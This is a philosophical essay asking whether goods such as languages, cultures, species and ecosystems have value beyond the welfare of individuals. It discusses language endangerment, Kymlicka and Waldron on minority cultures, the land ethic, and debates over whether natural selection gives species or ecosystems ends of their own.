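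*Group rights and shared interests* argues that a new and weightier interest does not emerge just because enough people share one. An orchestra can make a sound that no collection of separate instruments could because its members play different parts of one composition. People who merely share an interest are more like an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which only makes the note louder. The paper also argues that Raz's conditions for group rights may give us no more than a bundle of individual rights. Whether they give us a group right or only that bundle, the conditions do not require a good that belongs to the group instead of its members.

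### Good for us and good for each of us

A good that requires several people may still be good only for those people. Chess requires two players and rules that neither of them invented, but the pleasure of a clever win still belongs to the winner. The political philosopher Peter Jones distinguishes two ways to think of a group's right. It can belong to the group itself, in which case the group needs a moral standing of its own, or the members can hold it together because each of them matters. On the second view, a culture can be collective in form, since nobody could have it alone, while the reason to protect it lies wholly in the interests of the people who share it.

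Hartney similarly argues that people may have some interests only because they belong to a group, but that one member's interest doesn't change just because another member's does. This seems to hold even for friendship, which looks like the hardest case for him. If Luis stops caring about Ana, their friendship is over, but Ana still has an interest in having it, which is why losing it hurts her.

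Jones's reply doesn't cover every interest that we ascribe to groups. A football club that aims to win has an interest in dropping a slow defender. As a member of the club, he shares that interest, although he personally would rather play. Here the member's interest comes from the club's instead of the other way round. However, the club has this interest because it is an organisation with a stated aim, not simply because football is a team game. Friends who kick a ball around in a park enjoy something that none of them could have alone, but there is no club whose interests could conflict with theirs.

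Taylor could answer that Jones misdescribes what people value. Two dancers want to dance well together and think of the dance as "ours", rather than each wanting a private thrill that happens to require a partner. This is surely right about many dancers, and a good account of their lives would include it. But what people value is a separate question from who benefits. A father may want nothing for himself except his daughter's recovery, and the recovery is still good for her. Similarly, both dancers may care about what they do as a pair, and dancing well together may be good for each of them.

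Helfer and Camati quote Ruth Abbey's book on Taylor, and her reading of him leaves room for this. She says that irreducibly social goods are partly goods for individuals, who experience and enjoy them, and that the mistake is to think they are only that. To show that they are something more in the holist's sense, Taylor would need a case in which something is good for us but not for you or for me. His examples are not like that, because friends normally benefit from their friendship. We could invent a marriage full of candour and mutual understanding that leaves neither spouse better off than they would have been apart. Someone who thinks it is still good for the couple believes in group welfare, and the fact that a marriage takes two people does little to support that belief.

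Taylor's other answer is that we distort these goods if we treat a culture as a means to something else. According to Rothfork, Taylor thinks people who devote themselves to physics or music can't know beforehand what they will gain, because years of practice change what they understand and who they are. So they can't look for an easier way to get the same reward. This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks collective goods can only be instruments, but Hartney doesn't hold that view. Taylor shows that playing in a quartet need not be a means to some further benefit, but he doesn't show that playing would matter if it added nothing to anyone's life.

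Taylor's argument makes individualism harder for hedonists to defend, because they have to say that Nozick's experience machine could replace a friend without loss. Individualists who think that having a real friend is itself good for a person don't have this problem.

In the equal-welfare comparison, the lullaby singer lost a language and gained a friendship, which is just as irreducibly social. So even someone who gives extra weight to irreducibly social goods has no immediate reason to prefer the world with the language. Suppose we instead compensate her with something she can have alone, such as better health. Taylor might insist that no amount of health could make up for a language she shared with other people. If he is right, she is worse off without the language, and a welfarist can agree that her loss makes the world without it worse in that respect. If the extra health does make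 up for the loss, holists who still prefer the world with the language need a reason other than that nobody can have a living language alone.

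## Whether a culture or a language has value beyond its members

Linguists and philosophers have suggested several other reasons to think the world is worse for losing an old language. Languages are dying fast enough that it matters whether any of these reasons is sound.

### How fast languages are disappearing

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026), which uses a slightly lower Ethnologue total, reports that 3,193 of 7,159 languages, or 44 percent, are endangered. A language becomes endangered in this sense when its users begin to pass on a more dominant language to their children.

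In Hale, Krauss and colleagues' *Endangered Languages* (1992), a set of essays in the journal *Language*, the linguist Michael Krauss predicted that the coming century would bring "either the death or the doom" of 90 percent of the world's languages. He thought only about 600 of some 6,000 languages were safe, because they had state support or at least 100,000 speakers. The median language had 5,000 or 6,000 speakers. He called a language "moribund" if children no longer learned it, however many adults still spoke it. His forecast was an informed guess, and he admitted that many of his figures were estimates.

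Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, used a statistical model to test 51 factors that might explain why some of 6,511 spoken languages are more endangered than others. The number of first-language speakers was the best predictor. Languages tended to be more endangered where roads were denser and people had more years of schooling, and less endangered where they were in contact with many neighbouring languages. The best model explained 34 percent of the variation in endangerment. Much of the rest probably comes from local history, such as massacres or punishments for speaking a language, which worldwide data don't capture.

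Bromham and colleagues relied mainly on people's ages to forecast the loss of languages that a shrinking number of children were learning. If children have stopped learning a language and its youngest speakers are now in their forties, population statistics show roughly when the last of them will die. The researchers predict that unless more children learn these languages, language loss will at least triple within forty years, and at least 1,500 languages will lose their last first-language speakers by the end of the century. A third of those languages currently have little or no documentation.

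Krauss's 90 percent would be 5,400 languages, but he counted languages that children would have stopped learning by then, not only extinct ones. Bromham and colleagues left out any future decline in languages that children learn reliably today, so their figure could be too low. It could also be too high if revival programmes succeed.

Much larger losses came earlier. In a *Science* study, researchers modelled the number of languages over the last 12,000 years, starting from the sizes of 171 hunter-gatherer and fishing societies. Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) reports their estimates of 4,500 to 6,200 languages at the start and a peak of tens of thousands between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago. The decline seems to have begun with the expansion of ancient states and empires, long before European colonialism. Almost no direct evidence exists for these totals,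 so they depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

### A village that changes its language

Suppose the last three hundred speakers of a language live in one village. Nobody bans or mocks their language. But they like the language of the next valley, which gives them more people to trade with and marry, and over two generations they start raising their children in it. The grandchildren do just as well as they would have in the old language. When the last speaker dies, nobody in the village, then or later, has a worse life because of the change. Was anything of value lost?

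Papua New Guinea may offer the closest real parallel. It has about 840 languages, many of which are giving way to Tok Pisin, a creole used across the country. The anthropologists Dobrin and Kulick (2026) report in *They don’t see a problem* that speakers generally know this and often don't mind. Kulick spent thirty years on a dictionary of the language of Gapun, a village where he does fieldwork. When he brought copies there, people dutifully paged through them and put them aside. A linguist working in two other communities found that people wanted English lessons rather than dictionaries or story books in their own language.

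The parallel isn't exact, because neighbouring groups used to learn each other's languages, whereas today everyone is moving towards the languages of jobs, schools and Christianity. People can also be worse off for a loss that doesn't bother them. And it does bother some people, such as a younger Papua New Guinean who grew up with English and commented under the article that they worry about losing the languages of their homeland.

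In many other places, people did not change languages willingly. England suppressed Irish, and Spain banned indigenous languages in the Americas. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who says he is not an expert, reviews the arguments for preservation in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (2026). He mentions studies that link the use of a heritage language in disadvantaged communities with lower rates of suicide, substance abuse and unemployment. The causation is uncertain, because people who are already doing well may be more eager to study the language. Where the benefits are real, an individualist has a strong reason to keep the language alive, but that reason does not apply in the imaginary village, where nobody needs the language for these benefits.

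### A culture to choose from

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, defends minority cultures without claiming that they have final value. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) he argues from individual freedom. A girl can't choose to become a midwife or a priest unless the people around her recognise such roles, and she needs a shared language to understand why anyone would want them. Kymlicka calls the source of these options a "societal culture", which covers work, school, religion and politics as well as private life, and whose members usually share a territory and a language. Each person needs such a culture as a "context of choice", so a state that lets a minority's culture collapse can make its members less free.

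The villagers' grandchildren also have a societal culture, the only one they have ever known, so on Kymlicka's account they aren't missing anything. He accepts that people sometimes move between cultures, but he thinks this is too much to demand. He compares it to a vow of poverty, which some people take gladly but nobody is entitled to require. The villagers resemble those who take the vow gladly. They had a claim to support if they wanted to keep their language, but they didn't want to, and Kymlicka's argument gives us no further reason to regret their choice.

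Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz think that a culture also gives people somewhere to belong. In "National Self-Determination" (1990), they discuss groups, such as peoples, whose cultures shape most parts of their members' lives. Unlike a violinist's place in an orchestra, membership in such a group doesn't depend on achievement. Margalit and Raz think this secure membership matters to well-being, and that people's self-respect suffers when others despise their group.

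This explains why a sudden change of language can hurt. A man who has to start speaking the valley's language at fifty may never feel that he belongs there. But his granddaughter, who learns it from birth, belongs as easily as he did in the old language. Raz later wrote that there is nothing wrong with assimilation that is gradual and happens without coercion or disrespect for the people involved. The change in our village meets all of these conditions.

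Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need one particular culture at all. In "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992), he describes someone of Irish ancestry in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera and practises Buddhist meditation. Waldron thinks such a person can live well and choose freely. He agrees that we need stories and roles that make sense to us, but argues that they can come in fragments from all over the world. Kymlicka replies that the San Franciscan still works and votes in one English-speaking society, which has absorbed a lot from elsewhere.

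Waldron and Kymlicka disagree about what a state owes its minorities, but on either view the villagers weren't left without a culture they needed. On Waldron's view they didn't need a complete new culture, and on Kymlicka's they needed one and got one.

Individualists should still be careful about what "willingly" means. A mother may want the whole village to keep its language but speak the other one at home, because she expects her neighbours to do so and doesn't want her son left out. If all the parents think this way, the language can die even though they all wanted it to survive. Nobody forced them, but a school that taught in both languages might have left everyone better off. Our villagers, by contrast, would have made the same choice even if they had decided together.

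### What the rest of the world might lose

Although the villagers are no worse off, other people may be. Ken Hale, who organised the 1992 essays, gives the example of Damin, a special vocabulary that some Lardil men on Mornington Island in Australia used to learn during their initiation. They kept the grammar of ordinary Lardil but replaced every word, and could express virtually any idea with fewer than 200 Damin words. Lardil has nineteen pronouns, whereas Damin has one word for any group that includes the speaker and another for any group that doesn't. In principle a person could learn the whole vocabulary in a day. A mission forbade initiation early in the twentieth century, and the last fluent user had died by 1992.

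Hale considers this loss a disaster comparable to the destruction of any other human treasure. Damin is a remarkable analysis of the meanings of an entire vocabulary, and linguists who studied only English would hardly have guessed that such an analysis was possible. Languages can also store knowledge of plants and animals. Drug researchers who followed up folk remedies made from the rosy periwinkle found vinblastine, which doctors use to treat Hodgkin's disease.

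Individualists can count all of these benefits. Davis also points out that scientific interest is a reason to record a language carefully, but not to keep a community speaking it. And languages preserve mistakes along with knowledge. He quotes the philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, who notes that English once classed whales as fish and that some languages have caste distinctions built into their polite forms.

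Experiments support only a modest version of the common claim that each language is a distinct way of thinking, so that a view of the world dies with it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In one matching task, Russian speakers were on average 124 milliseconds faster when the colours fell into different categories, while English speakers showed no such difference. *Don't Cry for Eyak*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises the linguist John McWhorter's view that the idea of a unique cultural worldview in each language is romantic. A people may still have a distinctive outlook, but much of it might survive in translation.

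If linguists visited our village in time and recorded every word, story and plant name, outsiders would lose much less. Hale would answer that we can't learn from an archive what a tradition might have become. We have a small record of Damin, but we'll never know what later generations of Lardil people might have done with it. This is a loss if future people would have enjoyed the results. If nobody would have fared better, it is a loss only if the diversity of languages or the language itself has value.

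### Diversity and creation

If diversity has final value, the world became slightly worse when the villagers changed their language. How much worse depends on what other languages there are. If a nearly identical language thrives across the river, losing the old one hardly reduces the world's variety, but losing the last language of a family reduces it much more. The value therefore belongs to the whole collection of languages, and each one matters for what it adds.

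This view implies that the world was far richer in this respect 2,000 years ago than it is now, and perhaps poorer 12,000 years ago. It also implies that we could enrich the world by setting up committees to invent thousands of new languages and persuading families to use them. Few people who mourn a language have these consequences in mind. Hale wants to safeguard diversity because different intellectual traditions can grow where it exists, and an individualist might value it for the same reason. He doesn't treat it simply as something to accumulate.

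A more promising view may be that a language has final value as a creation. Krauss calls any language "a supreme achievement of a uniquely human collective genius". We wouldn't burn a great painting just because nobody would be worse off without it, and generations of speakers put far more work into a language than any painter puts into a painting.

This view can also answer the point about the committees. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin says he doesn't wish there were more paintings by Tintoretto, but would be appalled if someone destroyed one that exists. He thinks we value some things because of how they came about, without wanting as many of them as possible. Davis quotes a similar claim by Levi, that languages are valuable "only so long as they are the product of a certain kind of history". This seems too strict to Davis, who mentions that Esperanto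 is about 140 years old and has native speakers and a literature. But Levi's claim does explain why an unused language invented last week seems to matter so little.

Unlike a painting, which still exists when locked in a room, a living language exists only while people speak it. If we value the language as a system of sounds, words and rules, a full recording preserves it much as a score preserves a symphony, and the village loses little. But if we value the living practice, it can continue only if parents keep using the language with their children. A holist may think the world is worse when this practice ends, but that alone doesn't show that the villagers had a duty to continue it, since they also had their own reasons to stop.

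### Whose decision it is

Peter Ladefoged, a linguist who had worked in several African countries, replied to Hale and Krauss in the same journal with *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He praised their work but denied that linguists have to share their view. Tanzania was trying to build a united nation and saw spreading Swahili as an important way to do so. Many people there saw tribalism as a threat, so he thought it would be irresponsible for a visiting linguist to do anything that seemed to encourage it.

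Ladefoged also described a speaker of Dahalo, a Kenyan language, whose sons understood it but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he told him this. He was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he didn't. Ladefoged asked what right he had to tell the man he was wrong.

Nancy Dorian, who studied the decline of Scottish Gaelic, answered in 1993 that later generations often regret that their parents didn't pass on a language. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the father's smile settles the question, because his grandchildren have interests too. But it doesn't apply to our village, because the grandchildren there fare no worse.

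Ladefoged's argument about national policy in Tanzania carries less weight where a common language is already secure and people can easily speak two. The story of the Dahalo father raises the more basic issue of who has the authority to decide. Even if Dahalo has final value, it doesn't follow that a foreign expert may decide what this family should speak, and the father's right to decide doesn't show that nothing was lost.

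The writer Kenan Malik argues more bluntly that we should let such languages die. *Let them die* (2000), published in Prospect, begins with Marie Smith Jones, then 81 and the last speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language. Malik thinks languages like hers die because people want to join the modern world. He also thinks the point of a language is to let people communicate, which a language with one speaker no longer does. In *romancing the tongue* (2011), he adds that campaigners confuse the rights of individuals with the rights of groups. He agrees that people may speak whatever language they like, but denies that anyone else has to listen to them or pay to preserve the language.

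Malik makes a fair case against forcing people to serve as caretakers of a tradition. He is less convincing about how languages come to have one speaker left. Nobody can tell how many people would have wanted to speak Eyak if schools and governments had treated it better. He also says little to someone who thinks the world is poorer without Eyak but makes no demands on anyone. That person is mistaken if communication is all that matters in a language, but holists deny that it is.

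### Change and loss

Holists also have to say when a language has been lost rather than changed. Davis asks whether we should weep for the English of Chaucer's time, which was as different from any living language as many languages that people now try to save. Latin turned into French, Italian and Spanish. Nobody speaks Latin as the Romans did, but there was never a last speaker whose neighbours all spoke something else, because each generation learned its language from the one before and altered it slightly. The villagers took up a language that already existed, and no new language developed from their old one.

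Continuity of this kind reasonably distinguishes change from loss, but it doesn't explain why loss is worse. If a language's particular words and rhythms have final value, slow change destroys them just as a sudden shift does. A holist could reply that Latin's descendants made up for what disappeared, whereas the valley's new language would have existed anyway.

Cultures are harder to track than languages. Kymlicka distinguishes the existence of a culture from its character at a given moment. French Quebec lost much of its Catholic and rural character in the 1960s but remained a distinct society. Samuel Scheffler, in "Immigration and the Significance of Culture" (2007), argues that cultures survive only by changing, so it makes little sense to demand that either immigrants or their hosts keep a culture exactly as it was. He still thinks it would be odd to value something and see no reason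 to sustain it. But people who value a prayer or a craft usually do so because they find it holy or beautiful, not because it is part of their culture.

On this view, a culture may outlast its language. Dobrin and Kulick trace the indifference they met in Papua New Guinea to an old habit of reaching out to strangers by learning their way of speaking. The title of Kulick's earlier paper, *Language shift as cultural reproduction* (1992), suggests a similar view. If they are right, people who take up Tok Pisin are partly carrying on their culture, and an outsider who persuaded them to keep the old language for its own sake might be asking them to act against that culture.

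Chike Jeffers defends cultural preservation in "The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation" (2015). People can want a tradition to continue without wanting it to stand still, and preservation matters especially for those whose cultures colonial powers treated as worthless. For the Lardil, reviving Damin could be a way of rejecting the mission's judgement, but our villagers have no such judgement to reject. Jeffers gives people good reasons to keep up a tradition they care about, but those reasons don't explain what is lost when nobody cares to keep it up.

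Jürgen Habermas warned in the 1990s against conserving cultures as we conserve species. He was responding to Charles Taylor, who had defended measures to ensure that Quebec would still have French speakers in future generations. Unlike a species, a cultural tradition normally survives because the people who grow up in it are convinced that it is worth continuing. Habermas argues that a state can give them the chance to take it up but can't guarantee that they will. A guarantee would take away their freedom to say no, which they need to make the tradition their own.

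His warning is about policy, so a holist can accept it and still believe that something of value disappears when people say no. Hale wanted much the same freedom for the Lardil. He thought they should have been able to learn and use Damin for as long as they liked. He recognised that it might have disappeared anyway, and wrote that this "would have been their business."

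## Whether species and ecosystems have a good of their own

A condor chick doesn't have to decide that its species is worth continuing, as the heirs of a culture do in Habermas's argument. But the people who breed and release condors need a reason to do so, and environmental philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what that reason could be.

Conservationists have historically focused on species, ecological communities and natural processes rather than individual animals (Sandler and Palmer, 2025, *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*). That alone doesn't make them holists, since someone can protect a forest for the sake of the people and animals that depend on it. Philosophers disagree about whether we would have any reason to protect the forest if no person's or animal's welfare depended on it.

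### The land ethic

As a young man in the United States Forest Service, Aldo Leopold shot wolves because he thought fewer wolves would mean more deer. Later he saw mountains where the wolves were gone and the deer had eaten every bush and seedling, then starved. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he asked people to think of themselves as ordinary members of a community that also includes soils, waters, plants and animals. He proposed that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic ..." and wrong when it tends to do otherwise. Philosophers call this view the land ethic.

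J. Baird Callicott's *Animal Liberation* (1980) treats Leopold's maxim as a theory of value, though it could also be read as practical advice for people who want healthy land for their own reasons. Callicott contrasts the land ethic with the "humane ethic" of the animal movement, which gives moral standing only to animals that can feel and regards pain as the ultimate evil. Under the land ethic, plants, soils and waters count too, and an animal's value depends on what it does for the biotic community. Some bacteria may deserve more respect than dogs because they matter more to the economy of nature. Hunting deer can be permissible, and even obligatory where too many deer are damaging the land.

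He applied the same standard to people. *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008) reprints a passage in which he suggested that, because humans are omnivores, there should perhaps be about twice as many of us as there are bears, allowing for differences in size. More than four billion people were alive when he wrote this, a number he called a global disaster for the biotic community.

In 1980, Callicott placed all ultimate value in the biotic community and gave individuals value only in proportion to what they contributed to it. His view is roughly the reverse of value individualism. It goes well beyond value holism, since a holist can think that both a forest and each person's life have final value.

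The philosopher Holmes Rolston takes a less extreme view in "Duties to Endangered Species" (1985). He describes a species as a form of life that individuals carry for a while and pass down the generations. When wolves catch the slowest elk, they harm that elk, but over many generations they help to keep elk fast and alert. Rolston calls extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it ends the whole line, whereas other elk can take the place of one that dies.

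He is right that what keeps a species going can differ from what benefits its members. But wolves may be good for the elk species only in the loose sense that they help it survive, as schoolbooks help a language survive. Anyone who claims more has to explain what a species' own good is.

### The last man and the last people

Many environmental philosophers begin with an imaginary case that Richard Routley presented in 1973, in "Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?". The last man alive after a global collapse kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, examines the logic of the case and quotes the principle Routley was attacking, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. This principle permits what the last man does, because he has no other people to harm, but Routley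 thinks his actions are wrong.

Routley asks us to judge an action, whereas Moore asks us to compare two worlds, and Lamb points out that Routley didn't mention intrinsic value in 1973. We might condemn the last man simply because he destroys things for no good reason, whether or not they have intrinsic value.

Routley's second story makes that explanation harder to accept. In it, a large last generation knows that it can't have children. These people humanely kill all the wild animals, farm every field intensively and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping busy so that they worry less about their extinction. Routley thinks they still behave badly. Don Mannison, an early critic, believed that a world without valuers has no values, and he asked what Routley could say to someone who didn't share Routley's intuition.

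Even someone who shares it may not be a holist, because the last man kills many individuals. The animals lose the rest of their lives, which may be bad for them even if they feel no pain. Biocentrists, who believe every living organism matters morally whether or not it can feel, can also object on behalf of each oak and fern without caring about species or forests.

To test holism, we have to hold the welfare of the organisms fixed. Suppose a rockslide threatens two patches of orchids and the last man has time to protect only one. Each patch has fifty plants, which would live equally long and leave equally many descendants. One patch is the last of its species, while the other belongs to a species that grows all over the valley. A biocentrist who cares only about individual organisms has no reason to choose either patch, but a holist about species would save the rare one. Many of us would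 too. Still, this preference is much weaker than our horror at a man who kills everything he can find, and it may be a habit from ordinary life, where there are people to study and enjoy rare flowers.

### How natural selection could give a tree ends

Suppose we agree that the last man should save the rare orchids. It could be because their species has a good of its own, or because it has impersonal value. Critics of ecological holism have a careful argument against the first of these explanations, at least for ecosystems:

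1. A thing without feelings can have a good of its own only if it is organized toward ends of its own.
2. Living things get such ends from natural selection.
3. Natural selection gives ends only to the things it acts on, and it rarely if ever acts on whole ecosystems.
4. So ecosystems generally have no ends, and their stability is a by-product of what their members do.
5. So they have no good of their own.

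John Basl's *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* explains why people accept the first two steps. Weedkiller seems bad for weeds, although weeds feel nothing and gardeners are glad to be rid of them. If weeds have a good of their own, it can't depend on what we like or find useful. Evolution seems to provide a basis for such a good that doesn't depend on us. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is what a heart is for. Likewise, an oak has its traits because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view, survival and reproduction are the oak's ends, and drought is bad for the oak because it hinders them.

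Harley Cahen applied the contrast between goals and by-products to ecosystems in 1988. After a fire, grasses may come back first, then shrubs, then trees, until the forest looks much as it did before. This recovery could be a by-product of each plant growing where it finds light and water, like the noise of the heart, rather than a goal of the forest itself. Forests don't have offspring that inherit their powers of recovery, so evolution could not have favoured the forests that recover best.

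Rolston states the challenge in an essay on ecosystems. An animal's organs work together, but outside its skin everything struggles against everything else. Young pines smother one another, and black walnut trees poison their neighbours. He answers that we shouldn't expect a community to be as tightly organized as a body, and that this struggle has produced the creatures we admire. That may be a good reason to value ecosystems, but it doesn't show that they have a good of their own, since McTaggart's volcano also produced something valuable and nobody thinks it had a good of its own.

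Under this argument, species have little more claim to a good of their own than ecosystems do. Sharp eyesight spreads among hawks because sharp-eyed hawks leave more offspring, which doesn't require any competition between species. Basl thinks selection is unlikely to act on whole species or ecosystems, but may act on beehives, ant colonies and some symbiotic communities of different species.

### Beehives and corkscrews

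Those exceptions are a problem for biocentrists who want to grant moral status to every organism but to no group. Basl illustrates the problem with imaginary animals that pair for life. Some share the food they find with their partner, while others keep it. In a mixed pair, the selfish animal does better than the sharer, but pairs of sharers leave more offspring than any other kind of pair. If selection acts both within pairs and between them, a pair could have ends, just as an animal can.

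Biocentrists can't easily avoid this by adopting a different theory of selection. Some theorists hold that selection ultimately acts on genes, but then an oak has no more claim to ends of its own than a beehive does. Others think we can describe the same process in terms of genes, organisms or groups, whichever is most convenient. An oak's ends would then depend on our convenience, but biocentrists appeal to evolution to find ends that don't.

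Tools raise a further difficulty. According to Kent Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), the book in which Basl extends his argument, a corkscrew can be said to have a purpose as much as a weed can, because people select corkscrews for pulling corks. Basl accepts that corkscrews therefore have a kind of welfare, and concludes that having a welfare is not enough to make a thing matter morally. Dunnington adds that it may not be necessary either, which would allow someone to value a species without claiming that it fares well or badly.

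The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had raised similar problems in "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism" (1986). He argued that if a plant has needs because it can't survive without water, then a car has needs because it can't run without oil. He also criticised the popular argument that we should save every species because we don't know which ones will prove useful. If we know nothing about a species, we have no more reason to expect benefits from it than harm. Sober still thought environmentalists had something worth defending, and suggested that they might value a species or a wilderness somewhat as people value works of art, whose rarity and setting can matter even though the works have no interests.

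### Other accounts of what is good for a whole

Lawrence Johnson thinks that a species is itself a living process that maintains itself over time. He argues that it has an interest in whatever helps it function coherently as the particular process it is. A species that survives only in zoos therefore fares badly, even if the animals are healthy, because it has lost its place in nature.

Clare Palmer imagines a species whose members all live in constant pain and always will. Johnson could say that the species fares well if it keeps its place in nature and reproduces reliably, even though its members fare badly, but this makes it hard to see why anyone should care about the good of the species. Species also change. If the descendants of a fish eventually walk on land, it isn't clear whether the original process has flourished or ended.

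Ecosystems are even harder to define. An essay at OpenMind contrasts doctors, who treat one patient at a time, with ecologists, who must first decide whether they are concerned with a population, an ecosystem or the whole biosphere, all of which keep changing. In *The Land Is Our Community* (2024), Roberta Millstein defends an updated land ethic and treats a land community as a particular thing held together by the interactions among its parts, so we can find its rough boundaries by studying those interactions. Leopold described the health of the land as its capacity to renew itself. This is a sensible standard for conservationists, but it leaves open whether losing that capacity is bad for the land or only for what lives there.

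Katie McShane objects to the step about natural selection because it ties an organism's good to whatever helped its ancestors, which may no longer help the organism in a rapidly changing climate. A bird may fly north on the date that suited its ancestors and arrive after the caterpillars have gone. She also mentions a puzzle from Basl and Ronald Sandler. If engineers made a bacterium exactly like one that had evolved, the theory would imply that only the evolved one has interests.

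McShane also doubts that organisms are as separate as the argument assumes. Thousands of species of bacteria live in the human body and affect our digestion, immunity and moods. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* goes further, concluding that human individuals are themselves ecological collectives, so future ethics will deal only with collectives. That conclusion is hasty, because a woman has a point of view from which her toothache is bad, however many bacteria she carries, and as far as we know a forest has no point of view.

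That difference is close to the main point of Wayne Sumner's objection to objective theories of welfare, which Dussault (2018) discusses in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*. Sumner thinks we can use such theories to judge whether a thing is a good specimen of its kind, but not whether its life is going well for it. His objection applies to oaks as much as to oak forests, so biocentrists can't use it against holists without giving up their own view.

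McShane claims to show only that the usual argument against ecosystems having a welfare fails. Someone who says that draining a marsh is bad for the marsh still has to show that we aren't projecting onto it what we want from marshes. One option is to look at how a system maintains itself now instead of how it evolved. In a peat bog, for example, moss holds water and makes the ground acidic, which keeps out trees that would shade the moss. On some theories this is enough for the bog to have ends, and Basl notes that defenders of these theories accept that groups can have ends. But a candle flame also maintains itself, by melting the wax that feeds it. A theory of this kind needs some way to exclude flames, or it will attribute ends to so many things that having them won't matter.

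### A common good for chimpanzees

In *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (October 2025), Christopher Rice proposes a position between holism and the view that a species' good is only the combined welfare of its members. He distinguishes what is good for the chimpanzee species, as an entity over and above individual chimpanzees, from what is good for chimpanzees taken together as part of their species. He prefers to ask about the chimpanzees, because this avoids supposing that something without a mind can fare well or badly.

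Rice finds no simple way to calculate a species' welfare from the welfare of its members. The total can be high merely because the species is numerous, and the average can rise sharply because a few animals are extraordinarily lucky. Paul Taylor, a leading biocentrist, used the median, the welfare of the animal in the middle of the ranking. But suppose a new disease strikes a fifth of all chimpanzees, mostly animals that were already weak. The median may barely fall, although the disease is surely a serious setback for chimpanzees as a group.

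Rice's alternative is a "common good" of the kind that people ascribe to a society. It includes the welfare that chimpanzees get from the structure of their species, such as its social groups, genetic diversity and spread across different forests. It also includes that structure itself, so far as it supports their welfare. Rice considers a well-balanced distribution to be part of what it is for chimpanzees as a group to fare well, whereas it is at most useful to a single chimpanzee that others live in distant forests. He doesn't think the common good always takes priority over the good of individual animals, and he leaves open how to weigh them.

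We can test this view by varying the equal-welfare comparison. Suppose keepers could give every chimpanzee, in every generation, as good a life in an enclosure as it would have had in the wild. The animals' welfare would then come from the keepers instead of from the society and habitat of their species. Rice's account seems to imply that the chimpanzees would be worse off as a group. An individualist will ask why this matters if it never makes life worse for any chimpanzee.

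Rice relies mainly on our considered judgements. For example, it seems natural to say that climate change is bad for the chimpanzee species. But this could mean that climate change harms many chimpanzees by damaging things they all depend on, which an individualist can accept. Rice may have described well what conservationists protect, but the reason to protect it may still be the welfare of individuals.

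### Goats, flowers and loggers

On San Clemente Island, off the coast of California, feral goats were eating three endangered kinds of plant. Rolston reports that officials planned to shoot about two thousand goats, several for each plant known to survive. An animal protection group removed many goats alive but couldn't trap them all. Rolston thought the duty to save the plant species could outweigh the lives of the goats.

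Tom Regan rejects this kind of reasoning in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argues that animals with beliefs, desires and a welfare of their own have rights that we may not override for the good of the biotic community, and he calls the opposing view "environmental fascism". If a rare wildflower contributed more to the biotic community than one more human being did, Leopold's maxim would seem to require us to kill the human and save the flower.

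This is a fair objection to what Callicott wrote in 1980, especially his remark about bears. It has less force against a holist who thinks that individual goats and people also matter in their own right. She might conclude that it is wrong to shoot the goats and still believe that something of value disappears with the plants. Individualists can also favour a cull. A utilitarian could approve of shooting some of the goats now if they would otherwise strip the island and starve, since this may mean less suffering overall. Regan rejects that too, because he objects to sacrificing an individual for any larger total.

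People who hold a mixed view face their own difficulty, which is how to rank the things they value. Lynch et al. (2025) illustrate how conservation managers reach different decisions when they rank animal welfare, biodiversity, wildness and human culture differently. Even managers who agree on the ranking can disagree about what to do if they define welfare differently, or consider different species or time periods.

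Callicott moved towards a mixed view. Dale Jamieson's *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1998) quotes some of Callicott's harshest early lines, including one that calls domestic animals "living artifacts". Callicott replied that in 1988 he had already urged the two movements to work together. By then he thought of each person as a member of several communities, from the family to humanity to the land, and held that joining a wider community adds duties without cancelling earlier ones.

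He later added two rules for cases of conflict. Duties to closer and older communities, such as our families, come before duties to wider and more recent ones. But duties that arise from stronger interests come before those from weaker ones. Together these rules forbid killing people to reduce the human population, since people are close to us and have the strongest possible interest in staying alive. Callicott also applied them to the old forests of the American Northwest, where loggers' jobs conflicted with the survival of the spotted owl. The first rule favours the loggers, but he thought the second could reverse that result, because the loggers could find other work and an extinct species can't come back.

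This answers Regan's worst case. However, under the second rule, we compare interests, and a logger has a clear interest in keeping his job. If the owl's species and the forest have no interests of their own, we can weigh only the interests of individual owls and other creatures against his. Callicott could avoid the problem by comparing how much value is at stake instead of whose interests are stronger, but then he would be relying on impersonal value.

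### Forests and languages

Many people would object if Routley's last people burned their paintings as well as their forests. Stanley Benn, whom Lamb quotes, thought that destroying great works of art would be a further cause for regret even if everyone were about to die. A painting has no ends, and as the philosopher H. J. McCloskey observed, a duty to preserve a great painting isn't a duty to the painting. So a thing might have final value without having a good of its own. Weeds may be the opposite case. If Basl is right, they can fare badly, but that gives us no reason to spare them.

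Someone who values a language as a creation can therefore set aside the dispute about natural selection. But she faces two questions that McShane puts to anyone who thinks biodiversity is good apart from its benefits. Why would it be good if it benefited nobody, and how much should it count when it conflicts with someone's welfare?

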